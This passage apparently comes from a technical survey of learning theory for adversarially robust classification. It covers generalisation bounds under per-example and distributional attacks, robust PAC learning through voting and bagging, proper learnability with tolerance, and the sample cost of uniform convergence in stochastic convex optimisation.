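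They then dropped the penalty and varied the image size from 196 to 784 to 3,136 pixels. The gap grew with the dimension. This is consistent with the theorem, whose extra term quadruples from the smallest images to the largest.

Each image was enlarged by replacing every pixel with four pixels of half the value, which kept its Euclidean length the same. The attack limit did not change, so the attack became twice as strong relative to the pixel values. For ordinary enlargement, which preserves brightness, the calculation above predicts no change in the relative effect of the attack.

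Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, ran a similar experiment with convolutional networks, again on 1,000 MNIST images with ten runs per setting, and found instead that the gap was larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136. The gap also did not grow sharply when the networks became wider or deeper. Chu's networks were nonlinear and were trained against a one-step attack, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that √d scaling is not a general law.

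### A finite list of alterations

If the attacker has only k ways to alter each image, a counting argument is another way to prove a bound. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved bounds for this case, but Yin and colleagues point out that such an attacker is weaker than one who can change pixels continuously.

A simple version of the argument works for any class of yes/no classifiers with VC dimension V. Whether an attack on an image succeeds depends only on how the classifier labels its k altered versions. For n images, that makes nk points in all. By a classical result, Sauer's lemma, the class can label nk points in at most (enk/V)^V ways, where e ≈ 2.718. The attacked losses on the sample therefore have at most that many patterns, and the complexity term in the standard guarantee is at most

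√( 2V ln(enk/V) / n )

With V = 10 and 10,000 images, this is 0.126 without an attack (k = 1), 0.158 for 100 alterations and 0.208 for a million.

The formula can give a useless bound for digital images, even though k appears inside a logarithm. Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so an attack of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of an image. Even with V = 10 and 50,000 images, the bound is 1.87, while the loss is between 0 and 1.

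However, counting alterations can greatly overstate the attacker's power. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that such attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. For linear classifiers on 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, the VC bound on the complexity term is about 0.68 with or without the attack. For some other classes of classifier, an attack can raise the VC dimension from 1 to infinity, in which case no bound of this kind exists.

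### Deeper networks

Neural networks have no simple formula for the worst alteration, which blocked progress for several years. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, sort earlier attempts into two kinds. Some covered only networks of at most two layers, where the attack can still be worked out. Others replaced the attacked loss with a simpler one. Yin and colleagues, for example, used a computable upper limit on the attacked loss of a two-layer network. This gives a valid bound on the attacked test error, but it compares that error with the simpler loss on the training set, so it does not bound the generalisation gap.

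The usual proofs for deep networks go layer by layer, treating the outputs of the earlier layers on the training images as fixed data and measuring the complexity of the next layer on those data. This approach does not work under attack because the altered images depend on the whole network. Changing the last layer changes the worst-case alteration, which changes the input to every earlier layer.

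Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks on the same altered image. Suppose network A has a higher attacked loss on some image than network B, and take the alteration that is worst for A. B's attacked loss is at least its loss on that altered image, so the two attacked losses differ by at most as much as the networks' losses on it. Xiao and colleagues call this image an intermediate adversarial example. Two networks that agree closely on every permitted alteration therefore have similar attacked losses, and proving this doesn't require a formula for the attack. A finite grid of networks can then approximate the whole class.

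Their bound, ignoring constants, is

(B + ρ) h √(l log l) M₁ ⋯ M_l / √n

for a network with l layers, where B is the largest length of an image, ρ is the length of the attack and h is the width of the widest layer, counting the input. Each M_j limits the size of a layer's weights, treated as one long list. The attack enters only through B + ρ. Changing 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves an image by a length of 1.74, so for images of length 27.7 it again raises the bound by about 6%.

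The bound is far too large to be useful. With four layers and n = 50,000, it is about 950 times the product of the M_j. An older bound for the case without an attack, which grows like 2^l instead of with the width, gives about 2 times the product. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound and found in experiments that networks with larger weights had larger gaps. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but not its size.

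Yin and colleagues also give a lower bound for networks. If the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) is at most r, the complexity of the attacked margins is at least a constant times r times the sum of two terms. For the CIFAR-sized example, the two terms are again 0.124 and 0.0078. A lower bound on complexity limits what uniform convergence can prove, but it doesn't show that a trained network must have a gap of that size.

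Chu gives a bound on the attack's effect that does not grow with width or depth. An attack of a given size cannot raise the loss by more than that size times the steepest slope of the loss, so the complexities with and without the attack differ by at most this amount. But the bound does not shrink with more data. For the linear classifier above, with a loss of slope 1, the bound would be 1.74, while the actual difference is at most 0.0078.

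An attack's effect on complexity is easy to bound when the attack barely changes the class of models. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most L, with squared loss. For any such function, the highest and lowest values that an attacker can produce near each input are also functions of slope at most L. The attacked loss is the larger of the squared losses of these two functions, and the complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the two complexities. An attack therefore at most doubles the complexity.

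This class is so large that its complexity falls very slowly with n when inputs have many dimensions, which is a bigger problem than the doubling. More and colleagues also show when a gap is unavoidable. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance 0.25, so that no model can have an expected squared loss below 0.25. If a model has a training loss of 0.04 and the attacker can move its predictions by at most 0.1, its attacked training loss is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The gap is then at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

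### An adversary who moves probability

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* treats an attack as a shift of the data distribution, which avoids analysing the attacked loss. Because the shift depends on the model, the bound has to cover every distribution that an attack could produce. An attacker who moves each image by at most ρ also moves the distribution by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance. So r(w) is at most the largest expected loss over all distributions within ρ of the true one.

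This brings back a shared adversary, which picks one distribution from the ball around the true distribution. It is stronger than the per-example attacker because it only has to keep the average movement within ρ. Suppose every scan lies at distance 1 from the classifier's decision boundary and ρ is 0.1. The per-example attacker cannot change any prediction, but the distributional adversary can move 10% of the scans across the boundary, which gives an error rate of 10%. Chu shows that the two adversaries are essentially the same if the limit applies to the furthest movement of any point instead of the average.

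Limiting the average might seem to tie all the data points together, but a duality theorem separates them again. The largest expected loss over the ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + E max over z′ of ( f(w;z′) − λ·distance(z,z′) ) ]

Here f(w;z′) is the ordinary loss at a point z′, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance the adversary moves a data point. Once λ is fixed, the adversary attacks each point separately. In the example, λ = 1 is just large enough that the adversary gains nothing by crossing the boundary, so the expectation is 0 and the total is λρ = 0.1, as it should be.

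The sample version is again an average, so the tools for per-example attacks apply, with one extra parameter λ to cover. An earlier bound of this type, by Lee and Raginsky, went to infinity as ρ went to 0. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* avoids this by assuming that the loss cannot rise too steeply as a point moves. At ρ = 0, its bound reduces to the ordinary bound for learning without an attack.

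### When robustness needs more data

Upper bounds cannot show that robust learning is harder, because they may be loose. Schmidt and colleagues prove that it is harder in a model where the ordinary problem is very easy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is yθ plus Gaussian noise. The vector θ has d entries of typical size 1, and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which is a small constant times d^{1/4}. The label is hard to predict from a single pixel but easy to predict from all of them together. One labelled example (x, y) is enough to build a linear classifier, with weights yx, whose error rate is at most 1%.

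If an attacker can change each entry of x_i by γ, the average of y_i x_i over n examples is still a good set of weights, but only once n reaches the order of γ²√d. No learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about γ²√d / log d examples.

The formula for the attacked margin explains the upper bound. Each weight is the true θ_j plus noise that shrinks like σ/√n. The noise barely affects the average margin, because it is as likely to help as to hurt. But it adds to ‖w‖₁, which makes every attack more damaging.

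For example, let d = 3,072, let each θ_j be 1 or −1, and let σ = 4.47 and γ = 0.25. With one training example, the classifier's error rate is 0.4% without an attack and 41% under attack, because the attack removes 91% of the average margin. With four examples, the error rate under attack is 0.6%. The classifier needs few extra examples here, but the number grows with √d.

In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker uses just one alteration per class. The attacker takes v, the best estimate of θ from the sample, subtracts it from every image with label +1 and adds it to every image with label −1. Given the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The attack is allowed if no entry of v exceeds γ, and the log d in the theorem comes from the largest of the d entries. This condition is hard to meet. At the noise level above, the lower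 bound on the error rate after one example is practically zero for d = 3,072 and reaches 0.48 only at around two million dimensions.

The separation also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every pixel is exactly 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with γ below 1, and a single example is then enough.

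Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. Adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues report that later training methods have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to about 20 points, with roughly 80% on the training set and 60% on the test set.

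*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, up to constant factors, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, whatever alterations the attacker may use. This is compatible with the Gaussian result because the theorem concerns the hardest distribution for each class. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, that distribution already requires a number of examples proportional to d without any attack, which is more than the √d that robustness requires in the Gaussian model. Minimax empirical risk minimisation alone cannot achieve this bound for every class, since Montasser and colleagues showed that some classes are robustly learnable only by improper learners.

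## Can a robust predictor be learned when uniform convergence fails?

Uniform convergence is the usual reason to trust minimax empirical risk minimisation against an attacker who alters each example separately. Montasser and colleagues show that this method succeeds if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension, with a number of examples proportional to that dimension. The class contains the attacked loss of each classifier, which is 1 on an example if some permitted alteration fools the classifier and 0 otherwise. If an attack makes the dimension infinite, every proper learner can fail, but a learner that combines several classifiers can still succeed.

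Most of the results below concern the realisable setting, in which some classifier in the class has zero worst-case risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. V is the VC dimension of the class itself, without any attack.

### Classifiers with private mistakes

Suppose two X-rays, x₁ and x₂, both come from patients with pneumonia, and no image is a permitted alteration of both. Montasser and colleagues' construction gives four classifiers that label almost every image as pneumonia. The exceptions are isolated altered images that a classifier wrongly labels as pneumonia-free, and no two classifiers share an exception.

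| Classifier | Mistakes near x₁ | Mistakes near x₂ | Attacked loss on x₁ | Attacked loss on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | one | none | 1 | 0 |
| C | none | one | 0 | 1 |
| D | one | one | 1 | 1 |

B and D both have a mistake near x₁, but at different images.

These four classifiers have VC dimension 1. Labelling two images in every possible way would require one classifier to report no pneumonia on both, and so to be wrong on both. No other classifier would then be wrong on either image, so none could label one healthy and the other ill. But the robust loss class has VC dimension at least 2, because the last two columns of the table contain all four patterns of 0 and 1.

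With three X-rays there are eight classifiers, one for each pattern of three losses. They make 12 mistakes in total, four near each X-ray, and no two classifiers share a mistake. With m X-rays there are 2^m classifiers. Their VC dimension is still at most 1, but the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at least m.

Each X-ray needs 2^(m−1) altered versions to contain the mistakes, so an attacker with only k alterations per image can raise the dimension only to about log₂ k. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes need a number of examples that grows like log k.

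### Why every proper learner fails

To make a proper learner fail when it sees n examples, we take 3n X-rays and keep only the classifiers that make mistakes near exactly n of them. We then choose 2n of the X-rays at random and make the data distribution uniform over them. One of the classifiers we kept makes all its mistakes near the other n X-rays, so its worst-case risk is zero.

For n = 2, there are six X-rays, the distribution covers four of them, and each of 15 classifiers is vulnerable at two. Suppose the learner sees two different X-rays. It must return one of the 15 classifiers, and its best choice is one that is vulnerable only at X-rays it has not seen. Two of the four unseen X-rays belong to the distribution, but the learner cannot tell which. On average, the classifier it returns is therefore vulnerable at one of the four X-rays in the distribution, which gives a worst-case risk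 of 1/4.

The argument is the same for any n. Each unseen X-ray belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2, so the expected risk is at least 1/4 on average over the random choice of X-rays. Some particular choice must therefore give at least 1/4. The risk lies between 0 and 1, so a mean of 1/4 implies that it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (If the probability were lower, the mean would be below 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.)

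For every sample size n, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 such that every proper learner has a worst-case risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some distribution, even though the class contains a perfect classifier for that distribution.

More data would help in the example with six X-rays, because a learner with 50 examples would almost certainly see all four X-rays that matter. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine the classes for all sample sizes into one. Each n gets its own group of 3n X-rays, and every classifier misreads all X-rays outside its own group. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, and for any sample size, there is a distribution over one of the groups on which the learner fails. Enough extra data would let the learner succeed on any one of these distributions, but learnability requires a single sample size that works for every distribution,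 and none exists.

The theorem covers every rule that returns a member of the class, so a better optimiser or a different penalty on the weights can't avoid it. However, the class is artificial. Proper learning works for linear classifiers under the usual pixel attacks, which do not raise their VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether proper learning can fail for neural networks of a given architecture.

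### Three votes are enough

A majority vote of any three of the 15 classifiers correctly reports pneumonia on every altered version of all six X-rays, because at most one of the three is wrong on each altered image. Its worst-case risk is therefore zero. The vote is not in the class, because every classifier in the class makes mistakes.

Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. In the combined class, no sample size guarantees that the attacked loss on the sample is close to the expected attacked loss for every classifier at once, yet a learner that can return a vote among classifiers solves the problem easily. This cannot happen in ordinary yes/no classification, where uniform convergence holds for every learnable class.

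In general, the learner doesn't know where the mistakes are or whether different classifiers share them, so it needs a systematic way to choose the voters.

### The first general learner

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever alterations the attacker may use.

1. Run minimax empirical risk minimisation on every subset of a certain size, proportional to V, of the training examples.

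2. Replace each training example with all its permitted alterations, and merge any that all the resulting classifiers treat alike. This leaves a finite list.

3. Apply boosting, a method that builds a vote one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the items that earlier classifiers got wrong. Ordinary VC theory guarantees that for any weights, one of the classifiers from step 1 has a weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right on every alteration of every training example.

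4. Keep a small selection of the voters that still has a correct majority everywhere on the list.

The guarantee for fresh data comes from compression. The final vote v depends on only k training examples, those in the subsets that produced the remaining voters. For a fixed choice of these k, the other n − k examples are fresh data, and a vote with a worst-case risk above ε survives all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). There are at most n^k choices, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

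r(v) ≤ ( k ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k)

With 10,000 examples, k = 100 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.093. The union bound is over subsets of the sample instead of models, so it does not need uniform convergence over the robust loss class.

The weakness is that k is of order V × V*, where V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible combination as the input varies. For linear classifiers V* is proportional to V, but in general it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10. The number of examples needed can therefore grow exponentially with V. The learner also has to run minimax empirical risk minimisation about n^V times.

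### The best possible learner

Robust learning does not require finite VC dimension either. Suppose the attacker can turn any image into any other. The attacker can then make any non-constant classifier err on every example, so only the two constant classifiers matter. In the realisable setting, one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible function and so has infinite VC dimension.

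Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, looked for a learner that adapts to the attacker as well as to the hypothesis class. They first showed that their 2019 learner can be far from optimal because it uses the attacker's options only at the training examples. Adversarial training has the same limitation.

Their counterexample has infinitely many pairs of scans, one from an ill patient and one from a healthy patient, and each pair has its own ambiguous image. The attacker can reach the ambiguous image from only one scan of the pair, and which one varies from pair to pair. All the classifiers label the scans correctly, and between them they label the ambiguous images in every possible way. A learner that knows the attacker's options everywhere can label each ambiguous image without any data. A learner that knows them only for its training examples has to guess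 for every other pair, and Montasser and colleagues show that its worst-case risk can be at least 1/6 on average at any sample size. This doesn't contradict their 2019 theorem, because this class of classifiers has infinite VC dimension.

The 2022 learner uses a graph whose vertices are the datasets of n labelled examples that some classifier in the class gets right under all permitted alterations. An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels but a common altered version z. From the shared examples alone, a learner cannot determine which dataset z comes from. Choosing a label for z points the edge towards the dataset where that label is correct, and the learner is then wrong on the other.

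If no dataset has more than k examples on which the learner errs in this way, its expected worst-case risk after n − 1 examples is at most k/n. The learner chooses edge directions to minimise the largest such count. With 2n − 1 examples, its expected worst-case risk on the hardest realisable distribution is at most four times what any other learner can achieve with n. The proof converts the other learner into a set of edge directions, and the chosen directions are at least as good.

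The graph also defines a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable against a given attacker. This dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, under every choice of directions, a dataset with errors on at least n/3 of its examples. The number of examples needed to learn the class is proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. When the attacker can reach every image, the dimension is at most 1.

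This settled which problems are learnable but did not give a practical way to learn them, because the graph has a vertex for every possible dataset. It also left the exponential dependence on V unresolved. The best general upper bounds on the new dimension were still of order V × V* or the VC dimension of the robust loss class.

### Bagging

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the exponential dependence with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging (Breiman, 1996), which trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. For each predictor, Montasser's learner picks a number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs minimax empirical risk minimisation on them.

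The theorem holds for any class with finite V, any attacker and any realisable distribution, for n ≥ 4. If the number of voters is of order V* + ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the majority vote v satisfies

r(v) ≤ C ( V + ln(1/δ) ) / n

where C is a universal constant. V* now affects only the number of voters and not the number of examples.

The proof depends on the order of a maximum and an average. Let w_S be the classifier that minimax empirical risk minimisation returns on a sample S. Its expected worst-case risk is

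E_x P_S( w_S errs on some alteration of x )

which the private mistakes can keep above a constant at every sample size, on distributions that change with n. Now swap the maximum over alterations with the average over samples:

E_x [ max over alterations z of x of P_S( w_S errs on z ) ]

In this version, the attacker must choose one altered image that fools as many of the trained classifiers as possible, rather than a different image for each classifier.

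To bound the second quantity, Montasser fixes a rule that assigns one altered version to each image. Against a fixed rule, the task is ordinary classification with VC dimension at most V, and w_S makes no mistakes on its own training examples. A recent theorem on ordinary learning then shows that the average of p(x)² is at most a constant times V/n, where p(x) is the fraction of samples on which the trained classifier errs at the altered version of x. This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks the worst image against the whole collection of trained classifiers, since that rule doesn't depend on any single sample. The argument doesn't cover attacks on a single w_S, because those depend on the sample S.

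If a vote over all these classifiers errs on some alteration of x, then p(x) under the worst rule is at least 1/2, so p(x)² is at least 1/4. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most a constant times 4V/n.

The real learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies the argument to the uniform distribution over the training examples and tests each classifier only on examples left out of its training. A resample misses any given example with probability at least 1/e (about 37%), so this weakens the bound by only a constant factor. Averaging over the values of t turns a bound on the mean into one that holds with high probability.

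In the same paper, Montasser proved that the number of voters can't be much smaller. For every V, there are classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that runs minimax empirical risk minimisation fewer than V* times can have worst-case risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. For V = 10, that means at least 2,047 runs are needed. In ordinary learning, three runs of empirical risk minimisation on separate samples are enough.

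This is because, in these classes, if the learner has fewer than V* classifiers, there are always two images, one altered from an ill patient's scan and one from a healthy patient's, that none of its classifiers can distinguish. Some call both ill and the others call both healthy. A perfect classifier would tell the images apart, but the class is so large that the learner almost certainly hasn't found it. No way of combining the classifiers it has can do better than guessing.

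### Optimal rates

Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri independently reached the same realisable bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which appeared in September 2026, and also found the optimal rate in the agnostic setting. Let r* be the smallest worst-case risk in the class. For any class with finite V, any attacker, any distribution and any sample size n, their improper learner returns a classifier v that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

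r(v) ≤ r* + C ( √( r* (V + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (V + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where C is again a universal constant. In the realisable setting r* is zero and the square root disappears, so an excess of ε takes a number of examples of order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε. In the agnostic setting it takes at most order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε². Ordinary learning is the special case where the attacker can't change anything, and it already needs this many, so no bound that covers all attackers can be better by more than a constant factor.

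For example, let V = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Without the unspecified constant C, the excess is 0.0049 if r* is 0.01 and 0.019 if r* is 0.25. Montasser also proved an agnostic bound, but it has an extra factor of ln n inside the rate and does not improve when r* is small.

In the realisable setting, the learner trains a classifier on each subset of the n examples by minimax empirical risk minimisation and takes a majority vote of the 2^n classifiers. This is equivalent to keeping each example with probability 1/2, so Hanneke and Shaeiri call it binomial bagging. In the main step of the proof, they show that if we leave out each example in turn, train the vote on the other n − 1 and attack the one left out, the attack succeeds for at most 60V of the n examples.

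1. Let q be the number of successful attacks. For each such example i, pick an altered version z_i on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without example i err on z_i, and these make up at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers.

2. An average classifier therefore errs on at least q/4 of the images z_i. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers err on q/5 or more of them.

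3. The images z_i are the same for every classifier, so Sauer's lemma applies. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of errors on them, if q is at least V. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 2^n / (16 (eq/V)^V) subsets.

4. A classifier trained on example i makes no mistakes on any alteration of it. A subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit every example on which the pattern has an error, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do so.

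Together, steps 3 and 4 require

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60V. Because the examples are exchangeable, the vote's expected worst-case risk after n − 1 examples is at most 60V/n. For V = 10, about 12,000 examples bring this bound down to 5%.

The proof applies VC theory to the original classifiers on a fixed list of altered images, not to the robust loss class. A single classifier can still have many private mistakes, as in the X-ray example, but a classifier that is vulnerable at ten training examples can come only from a subset that omits all ten, and only one subset in 1,024 does.

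In the agnostic setting, a plain majority vote could have twice the risk of a typical voter, because an error in the vote only implies that half of the voters are wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the fraction of voters that report pneumonia as a score, and use held-out data to choose the threshold above which the learner reports pneumonia. Their analysis ignores the first α of each score's error, which multiplies the term in r* by about 1 + O(α) and adds an error of order (V + ln(1/δ))/(αn). The best α balances these two effects and produces the square root in the theorem. The learner does not need to know α.

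Training on all 2^n subsets is infeasible, but a random selection is enough. The number of subsets sampled depends on V* and only logarithmically on n, as in Montasser's theorem. The training runs are independent and can be done in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous ones.

Neither theorem explains the behaviour of large neural networks, whose VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training examples. Both also assume exact minimax empirical risk minimisation, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

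### Keeping a single model

Storing and running a vote of thousands of classifiers takes a lot of memory and computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a single model from the class is enough if the class has a finite projection number. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection dissents. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (kV ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the realisable setting. The class with private mistakes violates the condition. When all the classifiers for one group of X-rays vote, only one classifier dissents at each mistake, but every classifier in the class makes mistakes, so the projection number is infinite.

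Another option is to weaken the attacker. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, replace the search for the worst alteration with a random draw. Let p be the probability that a random alteration of an image fools the classifier. One natural loss equals 1 if p exceeds a tolerance ρ, and 0 otherwise. Mistakes that each classifier makes at its own isolated points would no longer matter, since a random alteration almost never lands on those points.

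But Raman and colleagues prove that proper learning can still fail for every ρ below 1, even with VC dimension 1. In their construction, all the classifiers misread the same region of probability ρ near each X-ray, and each classifier also misreads a tiny region of its own. With ρ = 0.1, the shared region alone brings every classifier to exactly the 10% limit, so an additional region of any size puts it over.

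A loss that rises gradually, such as min(p/ρ, 1), avoids this problem. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.99 at p = 0.099 and 1 at p = 0.101, where the previous loss jumps from 0 to 1. For this loss, ordinary empirical risk minimisation works for every class of finite VC dimension V, with on the order of V/(ρ²ε²) examples, up to logarithms. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity. For any fixed rule of alteration, the VC dimension bounds the complexity of the classifiers, and averaging over random rules can't increase this bound. The contraction lemma then multiplies the bound by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the loss approaches the worst-case loss and the bound becomes useless.

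The gradual loss also provides a guarantee for minimax empirical risk minimisation, although the learner never computes it. Suppose we judge the learned model ŵ by the mild loss, which is 1 only if p exceeds ρ, but train it on the strict loss, which is 1 if any alteration succeeds. The gradual loss always lies between the two. If its sample averages are within ε/2 of their expectations for all models, then

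mild risk of ŵ ≤ gradual risk of ŵ ≤ gradual loss of ŵ on the sample + ε/2 ≤ strict loss of ŵ on the sample + ε/2

Since ŵ minimises the strict loss on the sample, the last expression is at most the best model's strict loss on the sample plus ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this is at most r* + ε with high probability. Raman and colleagues call the argument sandwich uniform convergence. The resulting proper learner resists all but a fraction ρ of random alterations almost as reliably as the best model resists all of them. However, an attacker who searches for the remaining alterations can still find them.

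A third approach keeps the worst-case attacker but compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the benchmark is the best model against a stronger attacker than the one the learner faces. For instance, the learner might face pixel changes of up to 8/255 and be compared with the best model against changes of up to 9/255. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extends the definition to arbitrary sets of alterations by letting the stronger attacker use any image within a fixed distance of one the weaker attacker can use.

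Tolerance helps a proper learner if mistakes are never isolated. Raman and colleagues assume that whenever a model errs on an alteration available to the weaker attacker, it also errs throughout a small ball of alterations around it, all available to the stronger attacker. A finite grid of alterations is then enough to detect every mistake, and minimax empirical risk minimisation against the stronger attacker works. The condition rules out private mistakes at isolated points, but they show that linear classifiers satisfy it under the usual limits on the size of the attack.

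*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) removes the condition with a learner whose output is similar to a member of the class but is not itself in the class. The number of examples it needs is linear in V. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that a fully proper learner is impossible in general even with tolerance, again for classes of VC dimension 1.

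Tolerance was originally also expected to reduce the amount of data needed, but bagging now needs less data without it. According to Montasser, the best earlier bound with tolerance was of order V(ln V + d ln(1 + 1/τ))/ε, where d is the number of pixel values and τ is the stronger attacker's extra reach as a fraction of the weaker one's. For 3,072 pixel values and limits of 8/255 and 9/255, the factor multiplying V/ε is about 6,750 before constants. Bagging removes this factor, but it outputs a vote that may not resemble any single model in the class.

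## Why does uniform convergence ask for more data than a game needs?

Uniform convergence failed in the last section because classifiers could make isolated mistakes that no fixed sample size was sure to reveal. In many other games it holds, but only with far more data than a good learner needs. The sample may have to grow with the number of parameters, or cover every data source in full. The guarantee also has to hold for models that the learner would never return, and for combinations of model and sample that training would never produce.

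### Paying for every parameter

The simplest place to measure this waste is stochastic convex optimisation. The model w is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and the loss on each data point is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w with slope at most 1. There is no adversary, so we can treat the problem as a game whose adversary has only one choice. A theorem about all convex games must cover this one, so any lower bound on the data this problem needs also applies to the theorem. The lower bound still holds if we require the adversary's objective to be curved, because we can subtract θ² from the loss. The adversary then picks θ = 0, and r(w) stays the same.

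Several algorithms get within ε of the best model with about 1/ε² data points, whatever the dimension d. For example, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over n data points, which takes one small downhill step per point, has an expected excess risk of at most 1/√n. By contrast, Feldman (2016) proved in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that uniform convergence needs on the order of d/ε² points.

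The basic construction uses a set of unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. In d dimensions, such a set can contain at least 2^(d/6) vectors. Each data point is a random subset that includes each vector independently with probability 1/2. The loss of a model w is the larger of 1/2 and its largest inner product with a vector in the subset. The model w = 0 therefore always has a loss of 1/2, the lowest possible. If w is one of the vectors in the set, its loss is 1 when the subset contains it and 1/2 otherwise, so its risk is 3/4.

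With n data points, a given direction is missing from every subset with probability 2^(−n). If n is at most d/6, there are at least 2^n directions, and with probability at least 63%, one or more of them is missing from every subset. Such a direction ties with the best model on the sample, with an average loss of 1/2, but its risk is 1/4 higher. With 6,000 parameters, 1,000 data points are too few to rule this out, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent would have an expected excess of at most 0.032.

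An algorithm that minimises empirical risk could still return w = 0 in this example. Feldman asked whether the only minimiser could be a bad one when d is only proportional to n. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proves that it can. In its example d is 6n, and with probability at least 1/2 the sample has a unique minimiser whose excess risk does not shrink as n grows. Every model whose empirical risk is within about n^(−1.5) of the minimum also fails, including the output of gradient descent run for long enough.

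The algorithms that succeed on every such problem don't push the empirical risk that low. For example, minimising the empirical risk plus λ/2 times the squared length of w, with λ about 1/√n, gives an expected excess risk of order 1/√n. A proof that uses only the learner's good fit to the sample therefore can't remove the dependence on d.

### Why minimisers need less data than uniform convergence

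Uniform convergence is wasteful even for a learner that does minimise the empirical risk. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that every empirical minimiser is within ε of the best model once n is about d/ε + 1/ε², which matches Feldman's lower bound for minimisers up to logarithms. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

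| Goal | Data points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and fresh risk agree for every model | d/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Every empirical minimiser is good | d/ε + 1/ε² | 1,010,000 |
| A suitable algorithm is good | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The saving in the second row comes from small variance, which also makes some coins easier to tell apart than others. Telling a coin that lands heads 49.9% of the time from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time takes about 680,000 tosses, with a 5% probability of each error. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes only about 16,000, because rare events have a small variance.

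Carmon and colleagues find a quantity that behaves like the second kind of coin. Let w₀ be the best model, and suppose for simplicity that the loss is smooth and w₀ has length below 1. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss at w₀ on the data point z. For any model w, define

b(w;z) = f(w;z) − f(w₀;z) − g(z)·(w − w₀)

The quantity b(w;z) is the height of the loss above its tangent at w₀. It is at most 4, and it is never negative because the loss is convex. The mean of g(z) is zero at the best model, so the mean of b(w;z) equals the excess risk of w.

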